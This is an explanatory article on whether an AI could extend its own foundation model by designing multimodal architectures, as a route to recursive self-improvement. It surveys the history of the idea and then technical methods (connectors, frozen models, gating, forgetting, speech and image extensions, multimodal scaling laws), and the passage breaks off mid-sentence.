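# Self-improving AI that designs multimodal architectures to extend its own base model

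## The claim, its four premises and the terms it uses

The claim is that an AI system built on a foundation model could design new architectures that let it take in or produce images, video, audio and text beyond what its base model handled, and that later improvements would then come faster. A foundation model is a large neural network that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks, and the base model is the particular foundation model that a self-improving system starts from. An architecture is the layout of the network's computations. Each kind of data that a model takes in or produces, such as text, images, audio or video, is a modality. Designing architectures for more modalities is one possible route to recursive self-improvement, a process in which an AI system produces a more capable successor, which then does the same. A system might also improve itself by writing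 better software around itself, making its own training data or designing faster chips.

The claim joins a point about engineering to a point about speed, and the engineering could work without any gain in speed.

### From Good's machine to the "seed improver"

The statistician I. J. Good described the loop in the 1960s. Good (1962) imagined people building a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby, educating it, teaching it its own construction and then asking it "to design a far more economical and larger machine". Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, turned this into a short argument. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity, and designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. This conclusion is close to true by definition, because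 Good assumed a machine that was already better than people at design. The claim about multimodal architectures starts with a foundation model, which is not guaranteed to have that ability, so its defenders have to demonstrate it by experiment.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, supplied the term "seed AI". *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) defines it as an AI "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". Modalities were part of the idea from the start, since new senses come first in the paper's list of advantages that an artificial mind might have over a human one. The paper's example is a sense for program code. Yudkowsky compares human programmers to a painter with no visual cortex who puts down one pixel at a time. An AI that perceived code directly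 might beat people at programming well before it matched them in general intelligence, and programming is the skill that a self-modifying program needs.

The later claim differs from this in two ways. Yudkowsky expected human programmers to build the sense for code and give it to the AI. The link from a sense for code to self-improvement also does not extend to video or sound, because being able to watch films does not make a system a better programmer. Yudkowsky (2006) wrote in a mailing-list message, *Re: strong and weakly self improving processes*, that many of the opinions in the 2002 text had since changed.

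An earlier version of Wikipedia's article *Recursive self-improvement* presented the AI as the designer of its own modalities. It described a hypothetical "seed improver", a code base that human engineers would give a future language model so that it could plan, write, test and run programs. Such a system might then, among other things, clone itself, plan new chips and develop "new and novel multimodal architectures" to improve its underlying foundation model. The article gave no citation for the item on architectures and didn't explain how the system would design them. The item was still in a copy labelled March 2026, but editors have since removed it.

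"Seed improver" also has a narrower, working meaning in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023). There it is a program that prompts a language model for candidate improvements to a piece of code and returns the candidate with the best score. STOP then runs the program on its own code:

I_t = I_{t−1}(û, I_{t−1}, L)

Here I_t is the improver after t rounds, û is a score for how well an improver improves other programs, and L is the language model, which has no subscript because it is the same in every round. STOP therefore changes the software around a model, whereas the Wikipedia item was about changing the model itself.

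### What there is to change in a model

Most current foundation models are transformers. A transformer takes a sequence of tokens, such as pieces of words or patches of an image, and represents each token as a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention computes how relevant the other tokens are to a given token and adds a mix of their vectors, weighted by relevance, to that token's vector. A small network then processes each token's vector separately. In a model that writes text, attention uses only earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one, appends it to the sequence, and repeats the computation.

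The layers can process any vectors of the right length, whether or not they represent text, so a photograph can be included in the sequence alongside words. An encoder (a network that turns raw images, sound or video into vectors) converts the photograph, and a connector (a small trained network) maps the resulting vectors into the language model's input space. Whether the layers compute anything useful from them depends on training.

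Four things determine what such a system can do, and people who talk about an AI "improving itself" often don't distinguish between them. The architecture is the network's layout, such as how many layers it has, which tokens attend to which, and where an image enters. The weights are the numbers in the network that training sets. The training data are the examples used to set them. Ordinary software around the network writes the prompts, stores notes between sessions and connects the model to tools. Adding layers changes the architecture, further training on medical text changes the weights, and adding a web browser changes only the software.

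In their survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) represent an AI agent at time t as a pair, A_t = (θ_t, Σ_t). Here θ_t is the model's weights and Σ_t is the scaffold, meaning the surrounding prompts, memory, tools and control logic. They define self-improvement as a durable change to either part, driven by a signal that the agent's own activity produces, such as a test result, a critique or a proposed edit. They sort current methods by which part changes. Scaffold changes are typically faster and easier to undo, while weight changes are slower and more expensive but have more general effects.

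The pair (θ, Σ) has no symbol for architecture. Ren and colleagues discuss architecture in their history of the field, under neural architecture search, in which an algorithm searches for good architectures among options that people have defined. But their two update rules assume a fixed architecture. If we add α for the architecture, the agent becomes (α, θ, Σ), and the claim is about changes to α. Such a change costs more than a new prompt, because a new architecture usually brings untrained weights, and somebody has to find data and pay for training. Developers reduce the cost by keeping the old weights frozen (unchanged) while the new parts train, or by starting with a small-scale trial, a cheap training run of a small model that they use to predict how a design would perform at full size.

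It also matters whose α is meant. A research agent is an AI system that proposes changes to a model, writes the code, runs the experiments and uses the results. The target model is the one it is trying to improve, which may be the agent's own base model, its successor or an unrelated small network. Yudkowsky made much the same distinction in 2002 when he divided any self-improving process into an improver and the content it works on. In a weakly self-improving process, the improver stays roughly constant while the content builds on itself, as human culture has grown on nearly unchanged brains. In a strongly self-improving process, the gains also make the improver better. A research agent with fixed weights that designs better and better small models is only weakly self-improving, because the agent itself gets no better at research, even though its results may be impressive and may even come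 at a rising rate.

### The four premises

The claim needs four things to be true, and evidence for one of them is seldom evidence for the others.

*Extension* is the premise that a base model can gain a modality without losing the abilities it already has. Testing it requires measuring the new ability, and measuring the old abilities before and after the modality is added. Checking the old abilities matters more than usual here because the model is meant to work on its successor. A model that learns to describe photographs but gets worse at programming may still make a good product, but it has lost part of what it would need for that work.

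*Design* is the premise that an AI can find the architecture itself. It can be met to different degrees, since an agent may copy a published design, choose from a list that people wrote, or devise something new. Yudkowsky pointed out that an AI able to invent and test new algorithms need not invent good ones, or any that improve on what its programmers could do. An unfamiliar module that performs no better than the standard one is therefore weak support for the premise.

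The *feedback* premise is that the extended system is better at the research that produced it. Higher scores on image questions do not establish this, because that research depends on skills such as writing training code, reading results and choosing the next experiment. Adding a modality also nearly always means more training on more data, which could improve these skills by itself. A fair test would therefore compare the extended model with one that had the same amount of extra training but no new modality.

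*Compounding* requires that gains do not shrink faster than the ability to find them grows. Yudkowsky called this the ladder question, which is whether climbing one rung reveals enough new opportunities to reach the next. A process can pass the feedback test and still fail this one. Suppose each round makes the system 10% better at finding improvements but leaves the remaining improvements 20% smaller. Each round then yields 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88 times as much as the last, so progress fades even though every generation is better than its parent. In later work Yudkowsky framed Good's explosion as a question about growth from "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much a mind gains by using its intelligence to become more intelligent.

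*Self-Improving AI* (J. Storrs Hall, 2007) explains why design and compounding should be kept separate. If people can, given enough time, create an AI equal to a human, that AI could then create another at the same level. But this doesn't mean that either the people or the AI could keep improving themselves without limit, because a system may be able to build its equal, or something slightly better, and get no further.

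### Four cases

The table shows whether each premise holds for four particular systems, which makes the definitions easier to judge. "Possible" means that the set-up allows the premise to hold but does not guarantee it.

| System | Extension | Design | Feedback | Compounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A text model calls a speech recogniser | No | No | No | No |
| An agent follows a published recipe to attach a vision encoder to its own base model | Possible | No | Possible | No |
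| An agent invents a module for a different, smaller model | Possible, for the target only | Yes, if the module works | No | No |
| An agent's design goes into the training of its own successor | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |

The speech recogniser turns a recording into text, and the language model reads the text. The system now seems to the user to hear, but the model still receives only words, so a sarcastic tone or a second voice in the background is lost unless the recogniser writes it down. In the notation above, Σ has changed but α and θ have not. This arrangement may well help somebody do research, as a good search engine would, but it doesn't produce an extended model whose research anyone could measure. Commercial systems work this way on the output side. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists text as the model's only output and image generation among the tools it can call,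 so when a user asks for a picture, the picture comes from a tool that the model calls.

Attaching a vision encoder changes the model. If the old skills survive, the base model has gained a modality, and if the agent then runs on the extended model, its research might improve. But the agent implemented an architecture that people had found. If an agent can only follow published recipes, compounding would stall once it had worked through them, perhaps very quickly, and it would have to wait for human researchers to publish more.

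When an agent invents a module for a smaller model, it improves a network that will never do research and leaves the agent's own base model unchanged. This arrangement is the most likely to mislead, because the AI did discover a new architecture, and a reader may take that to mean that it improved itself. For that to be true, someone would still have to show that the module helps at the size of the agent's base model, and then train it into that model.

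Only an agent whose design becomes part of its own successor can meet all four premises. Even then, each premise could fail separately. The successor might process images well but program worse than its predecessor. Human engineers might have supplied the most important idea. The successor might be a better product without being a better researcher. Or it might be a better researcher, but the next improvement might be much harder to reach. A single generation cannot show whether gains compound, because that depends on how the gains of one round compare with those of the next.

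### Beyond which base model?

The Wikipedia item suggests a base model that handles little besides text. By late 2026 the leading models handled more than that, though less uniformly than "multimodal" implies. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists text and image input and text output for all the company's current Claude models, including Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI gives the same inputs and output for GPT-6 Astra and marks audio and video as "not supported". Both companies offer these models for long and difficult work, and OpenAI names coding and research among the uses. Neither company says why these models lack audio and video. The reason could be that hearing and watching do little for a model's research, but cost or customer demand would explain it equally well.

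Google's models cover a wider range of modalities. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash* is a native multimodal model, meaning it was trained on several modalities together instead of having parts attached to a finished text model. It takes text, images, audio and video and produces video with sound. Google also keeps many modalities in separate products. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a list of the company's technical summaries, has separate entries for audio, image, video, music and robotics models. Open models vary even within one family. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* page describes every Gemma 4 model as taking text and images, but only three sizes as taking audio.

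So whether an addition is new depends on the base model. Sound would be a new input for Claude Fable 5.2 but not for Gemini Omni Flash. For models that already take in all the common media, the remaining additions are mostly new kinds of output, longer video, physical action and data from unusual sensors such as radar. Gemini Robotics-ER 2, which Google DeepMind (2026) built on Gemini 3.5 Flash for reasoning about physical space, still has room for such additions. It accepts text, images, video and audio in any order, up to about 128,000 tokens, which limits how much video it can consider at once. Its output is text, so another system has to turn that text into motion to move a robot's arm.

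## Adding a modality to an existing language model

To make a text-only language model answer questions about photographs, developers usually keep the trained model and attach an encoder and a connector to it, because training a new model on text and pictures together from the start is expensive. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Connector-S*, a survey of such designs, that a system that produces something other than text also has a generator after the language model. Developers usually take the encoder and the language model ready-made, so the connector is the part they are freest to redesign. In the notation of the previous section, α and θ both grow, but the old entries of θ can stay unchanged.

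### From pixels to tokens

CLIP ViT-L/14, a widely used encoder that learned by matching pictures to their captions, cuts an image of 336 by 336 pixels into squares of 14 by 14 pixels. That makes 336 / 14 = 24 squares along each side and 24 × 24 = 576 in all. For each square, the encoder outputs a vector of 1,024 numbers, which reflects the rest of the picture as well as the square itself.

A language model with 7 billion weights might use vectors of 4,096 numbers, so the encoder's vectors do not fit. The connector converts them. A common version has two layers:

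h = W₂ · g(W₁v + b₁) + b₂

Here v is a vector from the encoder, g is a simple non-linear function and h is the vector that goes into the language model. W₁ holds 1,024 × 4,096 weights and W₂ holds 4,096 × 4,096. With the two sets of offsets, b₁ and b₂, the connector has about 21 million parameters, or 0.3% of the number in the language model. A single-layer connector needs 4.2 million.

The software inserts the 576 converted vectors into the sequence where the image belongs, next to the vectors for the words of the question. The image vectors need not match any word in the vocabulary. During training, the system predicts a caption for each image, and the training algorithm calculates how to change each connector weight to make the right caption more probable. To do this, it has to trace the error back through the language model, but it can leave that model's weights unchanged.

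In *Multimodal Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, Arana, Etxaniz and colleagues (2025) followed this recipe to build a model that answers questions in Basque about images. They connected the CLIP encoder to Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion weights, through a single linear layer. First they trained only this connector, on about 2.8 million captioned web images, which took 80 GPU-hours. Then they unfroze the language model and trained it together with the connector on about 146,000 questions and answers about images. That took three to four hours on 32 GPUs. In total, training took roughly 200 GPU-hours, or about $400 at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

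Video is harder because it needs many more tokens. At one frame a second, a minute of video takes 60 × 576 = 34,560 tokens, so a model with a limit of about 128,000 tokens, like Gemini Robotics-ER 2, could fit less than four minutes. Averaging each block of four neighbouring squares into one vector reduces a minute of video to 8,640 tokens. It also cuts the comparisons in attention to about a sixteenth, because attention compares every token with all the earlier ones. But an hour of video would still take 518,400 tokens, and one frame a second misses whatever happens between frames.

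### Choosing a connector

Linear layers and small multilayer networks output one token for every vector they receive. Query-based connectors instead contain a fixed number of trained vectors, called queries, and each query uses attention to compute a weighted mix of the encoder's output. With 64 queries, the language model receives 64 tokens, regardless of the image's size.

Cross-attention keeps image vectors separate from the text sequence. Developers insert new layers into the language model, where each text token takes in a weighted mix of image vectors. The operation is the same as ordinary attention, except that the vectors come from the encoder instead of earlier tokens.

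| Connector | Tokens added to the text by one 336-pixel image | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| One linear layer | 576 | Long sequences |
| Two-layer network | 576 | Long sequences |
| Either, with fourfold pooling | 144 | Some fine detail |
| 64 queries | 64 | More fine detail, and a larger part to train |
| Cross-attention | 0 | New layers inside the language model |

Böhle, Royer and colleagues (2025), in *CASA*, measured how compressing image tokens affects a model's scores. Their uncompressed model used up to 1,156 tokens for an image. When they compressed these into 128 queries and then 32, scores on general questions about pictures fell from 60.6 to 57.8 and 56.9. Scores on charts and detailed documents fell much further, from 74.2 to 62.7 and 56.0. A system that has to read plots of its own training runs would do better with the longer sequence.

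They also compared cross-attention with token insertion, using the same 2-billion-weight language model and the same training data. Cross-attention scored 1.5% lower on average, with the biggest gaps again on charts and infographics. In a simulated live-video task, its most efficient variants handled over six times as many frames a second as token insertion, in less than a fifth of the memory. Earlier cross-attention models had looked far worse. One with 8 billion weights scored 59.2 on a chart benchmark where the new model, a quarter of its size, scored 75.9. Much of the architecture's apparent weakness seems to have come from how people had trained it, so a research agent that ranked designs by their published scores would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

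Researchers also haven't agreed on which of the simpler connectors is best. Zhu and colleagues cite work in which a multilayer network beat a linear layer, while Arana and colleagues chose a linear layer because another group had found that it beat more complex designs. The best choice probably depends on which other components are trained. A language model that is trained too can adapt to a crude connector, but if it is frozen, the connector has to do all the adapting.

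### Additions that change nothing at first

A new layer starts with random weights, so putting one into the middle of a working model would scramble everything downstream. Flamingo, a 2022 model from DeepMind, avoided this with a gate:

y = x + tanh(a) · CrossAttention(x, v)

Here x is the vector of a text token, v stands for the image vectors, and a is a trainable number, separate for each new layer. The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, and tanh(0) = 0. Training starts with a = 0, so y = x and the enlarged model gives exactly the same output as the old one.

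The cross-attention layer can learn even though its output is initially multiplied by zero. At a = 0, the rate at which y changes with a is CrossAttention(x, v), which is not zero, so the first training step changes a. The weights inside the layer then start to receive corrections too, and the layer's effect on the output gradually grows. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an introduction to vision-language models, notes that Flamingo has a second gate of this kind on the small network that follows each cross-attention layer.

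*Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022) tested the gate by removing it from a version with about 3 billion weights. The overall score on five image and video benchmarks fell from 70.7 to 66.5, and training became unstable. The new parts were sizeable, however. In that version, the encoder and the additions together had more weights than the language model, which had only 1.4 billion. The largest version added about 10 billion weights to a language model of 70 billion.

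The gate is useful for a system that modifies its own successor. If the old weights stay frozen and training goes badly, an operator can recover the old model exactly by setting every *a* back to zero.

### Forgetting, and the price of preventing it

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old abilities when a model trains on something new. A model uses the same weights for many skills, so training it on images can damage its other skills unless the training data also exercise them. Extending a model requires keeping its old abilities, so forgetting is the main threat to this approach.

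The losses in text ability can be very large. *Deep Pre-Alignment for VLMs* (2026) found that Cambrian-1-8B, a vision model built from an ordinary Llama 3 chat model, scored near zero on text-only mathematics and science questions. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, 99.49% of its answers were empty. The paper attributes this to a training mix with little text-only data and no long, difficult reasoning. Empty answers do not prove that the knowledge is gone from the weights, and some of the damage might be easy to repair. Until it is repaired, though, a model with this damage would be unable to do research.

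Training a model on a new modality can also damage its performance on older ones. *Wake up for Touch! Mask-isolated Tactile Alignment Learning in MLLMs* (2026) trained a small vision model on data from touch sensors, using a mask to keep the new training from changing part of the network. With the mask's "sparsity ratio" at 100%, the model's score on MMMU, a benchmark of university-level questions with images, fell from 40.9 to 1.3. At 30%, the MMMU score was 42.6 and the average touch score was nearly the same as at 100% (4.97 compared with 5.09, up from 3.53), so in this experiment the model could learn touch without getting worse at MMMU.

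Mixing text-only examples into multimodal training helps a model keep its text ability, though not always enough. Arana and colleagues found that their Basque model had become worse at text-only questions, so they added 29,000 text-only examples, 17% of the mix. Text scores recovered somewhat but stayed well below those of the original language model. They suspect they used too few of these examples.

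Freezing the language model prevents it from losing existing skills on prompts without images. It processes these prompts with the same weights in the same order as before, so the output is the same, and nobody has to test each skill for losses. This guarantee doesn't extend to prompts with images. Image tokens take up context space and attention, and the model may well reason less carefully about the text beside them.

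Freezing the language model can even improve performance on the new modality. When Alayrac and colleagues trained Flamingo's language model along with the rest of the system, the overall score dropped by 8.0 points, which they attributed to forgetting. The score covers image and video tasks, so the drop is only indirect evidence of lost text skills.

The drawback of freezing the language model is that it can't learn anything. If it has no useful way to represent the texture of a tissue sample, for example, the connector has to express the texture in terms the model already handles. Freezing can also have odd side effects. *VectraYX-Vision-1B* (2026) describes a small Spanish-language model for cybersecurity whose text scores held steady while only its connector trained. After the developers unfroze the table of vectors for the model's vocabulary, its score for choosing the right software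 tool rose from 0.08 to 0.17, but another text score fell from 0.190 to 0.110. They suspect that the frozen table had stopped the model from raising the probability of the marker that begins a tool call. These numbers come from single training runs, so they are uncertain, but the trade-off is plausible.

### Producing sound and pictures

The methods described so far only let the model take in new kinds of data. To produce audio or images, a system has to convert the language model's output into a waveform or pixels, unless it uses an outside tool to generate them.

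One way to add a modality is to turn sound or images into discrete tokens and add these to the model's vocabulary. For audio, a tokenizer replaces each short stretch of sound with an entry from a fixed codebook, and the language model predicts these tokens just as it predicts words. This approach is simple, but the model has to learn thousands of unfamiliar tokens, which requires changing its weights and training on a great deal of data. Changing the weights again puts the model's existing skills at risk. *Rosetta* (2026) reports that adding image generation badly damaged language ability in two standard designs for jointly trained models.

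With a separate speech module, the language model still composes the answer. As it writes, the speech module converts the model's internal vectors into speech tokens, which another network turns into sound. Engineers call this a "thinker-talker" design, and they can train or replace the talker (the speech module) without changing the thinker (the language model).

Language models extended to produce images often use a diffusion decoder, which starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step until an image is left. The language model's output guides this process. Diffusion suits images because it refines the whole picture at once instead of finalizing one patch at a time. GLM-Image, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, combines a transformer with a diffusion model to produce legible text in its images, according to DeepLearning.AI's news page *Large Multimodal Models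 (LMMs)*.

### Two frozen models that take in speech

*SPEECH-OMNI-LITE* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) added speech input and output to Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that already handled text and images, without changing any of its weights. A tokenizer turns incoming speech into 12.5 tokens a second. Each token has 8⁵ = 32,768 possible values, or 15 bits, so a second of speech becomes less than 200 bits and nearly all the information in the recording is lost. The tokenizer was trained to keep the phonemes, the units of sound that distinguish words. A connector with 415 million weights then maps the tokens into the language model's space.

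The connector is this large because transformer layers worked better in preliminary tests with another frozen model. The word error rate on clean English recordings was 3.9% with a connector made of transformer layers, compared with 9.2% with the best multilayer network.

The speech module was harder to train. The team first trained it on ordinary recordings with transcripts, but it failed when the model had to answer questions. A language model's internal vectors differ depending on whether it is repeating a sentence or giving that sentence as an answer. Recordings of spoken questions and answers are scarce, so the team treated each transcript as an answer and had another language model write a question to fit it. This produced about 1.45 million training examples without any new recordings.

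Trained on about 4,100 hours of transcribed speech, the system answered spoken questions about as well as Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which was trained on far more audio. It scored higher on one set of questions (85.0 against 79.7) and lower on another (51.5 against 61.6). It was worse at transcription, getting 4.4% of words wrong on clean English, compared with 2.3% for Qwen2.5-Omni. Its spoken answers also matched its written ones less closely. When a speech recogniser transcribed them, 18% of the words differed from the language model's text, compared with 2% for Qwen2.5-Omni.

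Tao and colleagues then moved the connector to versions of Qwen3-VL with 4 billion and 32 billion weights, retraining only the connector's last layer. On the larger version, accuracy on a set of trivia questions rose from 56.8% to 71.8%. If an extension carries over to the next model, a process that repeatedly replaces its base model doesn't have to rebuild the extension each time. However, all three models belong to one family, and the connector might not transfer as easily to a model with a different design.

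Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026) added only hearing to Qwen2.5-7B in *AzeroS*. They used two encoders, one for the words and one for the voice, each with a two-layer connector of 23.8 million weights. They trained only the connectors. Speech takes 6.25 vectors a second, or 375 a minute, about a ninetieth of what video needed in the example above. The small connectors worked well even though the language model was frozen and could not adapt to them, probably because these encoders supply 768 numbers for each moment of sound, whereas Speech-Omni-Lite's tokenizer leaves only five.

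AzeroS trained its connectors on responses written by the language model itself. The team gave the model a transcript with no instruction and saved its response. They then trained the connector until a speech recording produced the same response as its transcript. In a trial with about 3,500 hours of speech, they compared this with two other training targets, keeping the architecture the same. Training the system to transcribe gave a score of 22.26 on VoiceBench, a test of spoken requests. Training it on responses the model wrote when instructed to repeat the text gave 57.89, and using responses written without instructions gave 68.70. By contrast, using two encoders instead of one changed the score by less than 3 points in a separate test. Using the base model's own responses as training data is a modest kind of self-improvement, though people designed the method.

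The final system, trained on about 25,000 hours of transcribed speech and then in a further stage on voices, scored 73.13 at following spoken requests. The same language model scored 77.52 when it received the requests as text, without special punctuation that speech does not carry. Shao and colleagues treat that as the ceiling, since a frozen model can hardly do better with a recording than with the words themselves. Transcribing the requests with a plain speech recogniser and passing the text to the same model scored 76.05, slightly better than the final system.

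The extension improved scores only where the transcript left out relevant information. On a benchmark that also includes questions about the speaker, AzeroS averaged 77.25, compared with 59.98 for the recogniser. On emotion recognition, the scores were 71.45 and 50.80.

### New kinds of data from a few examples

Speech and photographs are easy to add because the internet is full of recordings with transcripts and pictures with captions. For unusual data, the shortage of labelled examples is a bigger obstacle than computing power. *Large Multimodal Models (LMMs)* puts the usual requirement at thousands to millions of examples paired with text.

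İnce, Martins and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-efficient Integration of New Modalities into Large Language Models*, sharply reduce the number of examples needed to add a modality with a method called SEMI. They first train one connector on images, audio and video together, then train a hypernetwork, which is a network that outputs weights for another network. Given a few examples of one kind of data, the hypernetwork produces a correction that adapts the shared connector to that data. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, which keeps the hypernetwork's output small. For a layer of 1,024 by 4,096 weights, matrices with a thin side of 8 need 8 × (1,024 + 4,096) = 40,960 numbers instead of 4.2 million.

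Three kinds of data are too few to learn a general skill from, so the team multiplied the encoders' vectors by random rotations and reflections. These keep the distances between vectors but change all the individual numbers, so each one acts like a new encoder. When real new data arrive, the hypernetwork generates a correction, and a short round of ordinary training on the same examples refines it. The language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, stays frozen.

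Tests of SEMI covered satellite images, pictures of galaxies, readings from motion sensors, and molecules. With 32 molecules and their descriptions, SEMI matched the best alternative's result with 512, and with 128 motion recordings it matched the alternative's result with 2,048. The advantage shrinks as the amount of data grows, and at around 10,000 molecules the ordinary method overtook SEMI. The scores measure how closely the model's wording overlaps with reference descriptions, so a model can improve its score by learning the captions' style.

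Of the systems in this section, SEMI comes closest to extending itself, because a trained hypernetwork does work that an engineer would otherwise do. But the hypernetwork only generates weights for a connector that people designed, so it changes the weights θ without changing the architecture α. SEMI also needs an existing encoder for the new data, and the language model still outputs only text.

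### What it cost and who decided

Adding a new type of input to a language model takes relatively little data if a good encoder already exists. Flamingo's training data in 2022 included more than 2 billion pairs of images and text, while Arana and colleagues built a serviceable, if much narrower, model with under 3 million. But such low figures leave out the data used to train the encoder. The speech encoder inside Speech-Omni-Lite had already learned from 450,000 hours of audio, over a hundred times what the project itself used, and AzeroS relied on an encoder trained on 358,000 hours. For a sensor without an existing encoder, that training has to be done first.

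This is good evidence for the extension premise, at least for inputs. It provides little evidence about whether AI can design the extension, because people made all the important choices. They picked the encoders, the number of tokens per second, which parts to freeze and which tests to run. Some of these choices look easy to automate. Tao and colleagues tried thirteen combinations of connector type, depth and learning rate, two of which failed to train, and a research agent could run such a grid without much ingenuity.

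Others required insight. In one case, someone had to work out why a speech module that could repeat sentences failed to answer questions, and then think of writing the questions backwards. In another, someone had to suspect that instructions were harming the training of AzeroS. Both ideas concerned the training data, so an agent that searched only for better architectures would have missed them.

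## Rebuilding the model around all modalities

A connector has to convert pictures and sound into a form the language model can already use. Developers can instead redesign the network so that the same layers learn from every modality. This changes the whole architecture α and usually most of the weights θ. It removes the limits of a frozen language model but puts more of the base model's abilities at risk, which makes it a harder test of the extension premise.

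### Three design choices

Developers first have to decide where to combine the modalities. In late fusion, each modality has its own network and their outputs are combined afterwards, as when an encoder feeds a language model. In early fusion, a single linear layer converts patches of an image into vectors, and one transformer processes them alongside the text from its first layer on. Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, trained 457 models at Apple to study this and related choices. As computing power grew, the two designs improved at almost the same rate when both started from random weights. Early fusion was slightly ahead at small sizes, trained faster and used less memory. After a final round of training on questions about images, early-fusion models with 1.5 billion weights answered 47.6% correctly on average, compared with 46.8% for late-fusion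 models. So a model that learns about images from the start doesn't need a separate encoder, at least when the images are small (224 by 224 pixels) and the model outputs only text.

If the model is to produce images too, developers must also choose what it predicts. One option is to turn everything into discrete tokens, so the model only predicts the next token. Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues did this with text, images, speech, code and molecules in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models* (2023). Each image became 1,024 tokens from a codebook of 8,192 entries. At 13 bits per token, the whole image takes up less than 2 kilobytes, so much of its fine detail never reaches the model.

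The other option is to train one network on two tasks, next-token prediction for text and diffusion for images. For diffusion, the training software mixes an image's vectors z₀ with random noise ε:

z_t = (1 − t) · ε + t · z₀

z_t is pure noise at t = 0 and the clean image at t = 1. The network receives z_t and the earlier part of the sequence, and predicts the direction from the noise to the image, z₀ − ε. To make a new picture, the software takes a couple of dozen small steps in the predicted direction. This avoids the codebook, but the same network now has to learn two quite different tasks.

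It therefore matters how much of the network the modalities share. In a dense model, tokens from every modality pass through all the weights. A mixture of transformers has separate weights for each modality, but attention still runs over the whole sequence. *The Multimodal Mind*, an essay that proposes such a model, points out that the attention operation has no weights of its own. An engineer can therefore freeze all the text weights and train new image weights that can still use what the text weights compute.

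A mixture of experts leaves the division of labour to training. It replaces the small network in each layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and adds a router that scores them for each token x:

y = Σ gᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x), summed over the k experts with the highest scores

Here Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ(x) is its score. With 256 experts and k = 16, each token uses a sixteenth of the experts, so the model can store many more weights without doing more computation per token.

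### One network for text, images and video

In *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026), Tong, Fan and colleagues at Meta and New York University tested these choices one at a time. They trained their transformers from random weights, because starting from a pretrained language model would have made it hard to tell what the multimodal training had taught. The standard model had 2.3 billion weights and used 1.5 billion of them for each token. It learned from web text, video at one frame per second, captioned images and recordings of robots navigating. It predicted text tokens and removed noise from images. The only pretrained part of the system was the image encoder, which stayed frozen.

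Many earlier systems used two encoders. A semantic encoder, which learns what an image shows, helped the model answer questions, and a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses an image so that a decoder can rebuild it, helped it generate images. Tong and colleagues compared two VAEs, three semantic encoders and raw pixels, and found that SigLIP 2, a semantic encoder, worked best for both tasks. It also beat a combination of SigLIP 2 for understanding and a VAE for generation. The team acknowledges that semantic encoders can still be worse at reproducing fine detail.

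They then combined the best choices step by step, using the same data and amount of computation. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. The DPG score measures how well generated images match detailed prompts.

| Design | Text perplexity | DPG score |
|---|---|---|
| Text and images share all weights | 15.93 | 0.45 |
| Separate small networks for text and images in each layer | 15.13 | 0.47 |
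| The same, with SigLIP 2 as the only encoder | 15.06 | 0.57 |
| The same encoder, with a mixture of experts | 12.49 | 0.63 |

The mixture of experts also beat a mixture of transformers. Part of its lead probably comes from size, because it stores far more weights than it uses on each token. But the comparison by Shukor and colleagues also supports learned routing, because their model did worse when a fixed rule gave image and text tokens separate experts than when a router learned where to send them.

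In a model with 256 experts per layer, most experts specialised in text, and later layers had more experts for images or for both text and images. The model used nearly the same experts when describing images as when generating them, with a correlation of at least 0.90 in every layer. No one designed the router to treat the two tasks alike, so this overlap supports the case for a single visual representation.

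### How much data each modality needs

A scaling law predicts a model's loss, meaning its error on held-out data, from its size and the amount of training data. Training takes roughly C = 6ND operations, where N is the number of weights in use and D is the number of tokens. With a fixed budget, a larger model therefore has to train on fewer tokens. Tong and colleagues trained models of several sizes at each budget, found the best size, and fitted two curves:

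N ∝ C^a and D ∝ C^b, with a + b = 1

If a and b are equal, model size and data should grow at the same rate. If b is larger than a, extra computing power should go mostly into data. Combining the two curves gives D ∝ N^(b/a), which shows how much more data a larger model needs.

| Model and modality | a | b | Extra data needed when N grows 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, text | 0.47 | 0.53 | about 180 times |
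| Dense, images | 0.37 | 0.63 | about 2,500 times |
| Mixture of experts, text | 0.41 | 0.59 | about 760 times |
| Mixture of experts, images | 0.36 | 0.64 | about 3,600 times |

In a dense model, the ideal ratio of image data to text data rises 14-fold as the model grows from 1 billion to 100 billion weights, and 51-fold by 1 trillion. No single training run can suit both modalities, so developers have to train too little on images or too much on text. With a mixture of experts, the ratio rises only about fivefold between 1 billion and 100 billion weights, because text benefits from more data than it does in a dense model, while images need about the same amount.

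It is unclear how general this is. *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) found a = b = 0.50 for both text and images, using mixtures of experts and discrete image tokens. For sound it found a = 0.62, so extra computing power should go mainly into a larger model. Shukor and colleagues also found nearly balanced values for captioned images (0.52 and 0.48), in dense models that generated only text. The need for extra image data may therefore be specific to models that generate images by removing noise from semantic vectors. A research agent that applied one architecture's exponents to another could easily choose the wrong balance of model size and data for a training run.

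### When modalities help each other

Whether a second modality helps or hurts the first decides if a rebuilt model can keep its old abilities. Aghajanyan and colleagues proposed the first general formula for this in 2023, after more than 250 training runs on seven kinds of data. For two modalities i and j, with equal amounts of each, they wrote the loss as

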